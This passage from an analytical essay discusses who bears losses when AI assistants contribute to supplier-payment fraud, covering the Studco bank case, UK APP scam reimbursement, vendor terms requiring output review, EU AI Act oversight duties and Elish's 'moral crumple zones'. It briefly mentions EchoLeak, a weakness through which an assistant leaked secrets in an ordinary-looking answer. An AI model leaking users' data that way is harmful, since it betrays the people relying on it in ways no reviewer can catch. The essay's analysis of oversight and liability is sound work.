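Courts have, however, ruled on supplier fraud that did not involve AI. In October 2018 the American company Studco received an email that appeared to come from its supplier Olympic Steel and gave new payment details. Studco sent four payments totalling $558,868 to an account at 1st Advantage, a credit union in Virginia, that did not belong to Olympic Steel.

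The credit union's software detected that the name on the payments didn't match the name on the account. But it stored the alerts automatically and no employee read them, CU Times (2025) reports. Studco sued and won at first. The Fourth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, reversed that decision because the law lets a bank rely on the account number unless it has actual knowledge of the mismatch, which would have required an employee to be consciously aware of it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

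This rule gives the receiving bank little reason to read its alerts, since an employee who read one might acquire the knowledge that makes the bank liable. Unread alerts don't protect the payer, though the appeals court may have been right that reviewing hundreds or thousands of them a day is impractical.

The credit union blamed Studco for not phoning the supplier. 1st Advantage's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) notes that the emails were poorly written and that the sender's address didn't match the one given in the message. If a company's clerk missed these warning signs because they read only an AI summary, that would probably not help the company against a bank, because the bank had no part in choosing the assistant.

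Studco sued the bank that received the money. Claims against the payer's own bank are usually difficult too, because American law generally treats a payment as authorised if an employee with the power to make it did so, even if the employee was deceived.

British rules are more generous, but only to individuals and small organisations. Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to reimburse people deceived into sending money through the two main domestic transfer systems. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) covers individuals, charities and microenterprises, up to £85,000 per claim. A microenterprise has fewer than ten employees and a turnover of up to €2 million, according to The Payments Association's *Businesses remain vulnerable to APP fraud despite mandatory reimbursement rules*.

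Suppose a seven-person shop loses £50,000 to a false supplier email. Its bank can deduct an excess of £100 and must refund the other £49,900, usually within five business days. The bank that received the money then pays half of the refund, so each bank bears £24,950. The shop would get nothing if it had been grossly negligent, which means much more than ordinary carelessness. No one has yet tested whether relying on an AI summary could ever be gross negligence.

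The firm in the supplier example is too big to qualify for the scheme. If it pays 200 suppliers £5,000 each a month, it spends £12 million a year on them alone. It would have to try to recover the £50,000 from the criminal, an insurer or its bank under ordinary law. The Payments Association notes that invoice scams and requests that falsely claim to come from chief executives typically affect businesses and, though relatively rare, involve the largest sums. The scheme therefore excludes many of the firms that lose the most to this fraud.

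### What vendors advertise and what their terms require

Vendors' terms usually make customers responsible for checking output. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use, for example, required users to evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. Users were also told not to rely on it as their only source of factual information.

In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit cited *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), in which Magesh and colleagues tested AI research tools for lawyers. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations, but tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. Those tools are now old, but the court's point that lawyers must understand a product's risks, even when it comes from a trusted supplier, would apply to newer ones too.

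Asking users to check the facts they can check is reasonable. But vendors often sell assistants as a way to save time, and a customer who follows the terms literally and checks every answer loses much of that saving.

Some failures also leave the user nothing to check. EchoLeak, for example, leaked secrets through an answer that looked ordinary, and only Microsoft could fix the weakness. A clause requiring customers to review output may be fair for a miscopied digit, but it is a poor reason to hold them responsible for a leak that no reviewer could have prevented.

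### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides duties between the company that provides an AI system and the organisation that uses it, which the Act calls the deployer. Its main rules on oversight apply only to uses it classes as high-risk.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under the article, they should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially when a system gives recommendations for people to act on. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

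High-risk business uses under the Act include screening job applicants, deciding on promotions or dismissals, judging people's creditworthiness, and pricing life or health insurance. An assistant that ranks CVs would therefore normally come under these rules. The Act exempts some systems that only do minor or preparatory work, but not if they profile people, so an employer could hardly claim the exemption for a system that ranks applicants on their personal characteristics. Paying suppliers, comparing software products and handling ordinary refunds aren't listed as high-risk, so the rules wouldn't cover the assistant that summarised the supplier's email.

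The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Before the duties apply, an employer can use Article 26 as a guide to good practice, but can't be fined for breaching it.

Neither article specifies who must compensate a victim. Awareness of automation bias offers only modest protection, since most people in the experiments missed manipulated answers even after a warning. The requirement to give reviewers authority and support may be more useful, because a reviewer needs both to delay a payment.

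### A named reviewer with thirty seconds per case

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the people nearest an automated system are often blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the blame they take protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

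One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel led operators to believe that a valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it, and the valve was still open. The operators made mistakes, but they were relying on a misleading display that other people had designed.

The opposing argument is that naming a reviewer gives somebody a reason to pay attention. At least five lawyers handled the Chicago motion, and each could assume that checking the citations was someone else's job. Some experimental evidence supports this argument. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave people an imperfect automated aid for simulated flight tasks. Participants who were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation-bias errors.

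Suppose the firm names the clerk as reviewer and allows thirty seconds for each of 60 cases, or half an hour in total. Three of the cases are changes of bank details, and a proper call to a supplier takes ten minutes. Those three calls would take the whole half hour and leave no time for the other 57 cases.

Being named may make the clerk read more carefully, and thirty seconds could be enough to compare an account number with the supplier's record. But a genuine change of bank also produces a mismatch, so the clerk would still have to call to confirm it. If the firm also expects all 60 cases by the end of the half hour, the clerk is in the position Elish describes, named on the form but unable to make the check because of a time limit someone else set.

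Her argument fits the sanctioned lawyers less well. The lawyer in *Farris* spent six hours on his draft and could have used some of that time to look up the quotations. He had the authority to delay the filing or ask the court for more time.

The clerk's position would be closer to his if the firm allowed ten minutes for every change of bank details and let the clerk hold the payment until the supplier answered. A clerk who then logged a call that never took place would deserve the blame, though the firm would probably still bear the loss.
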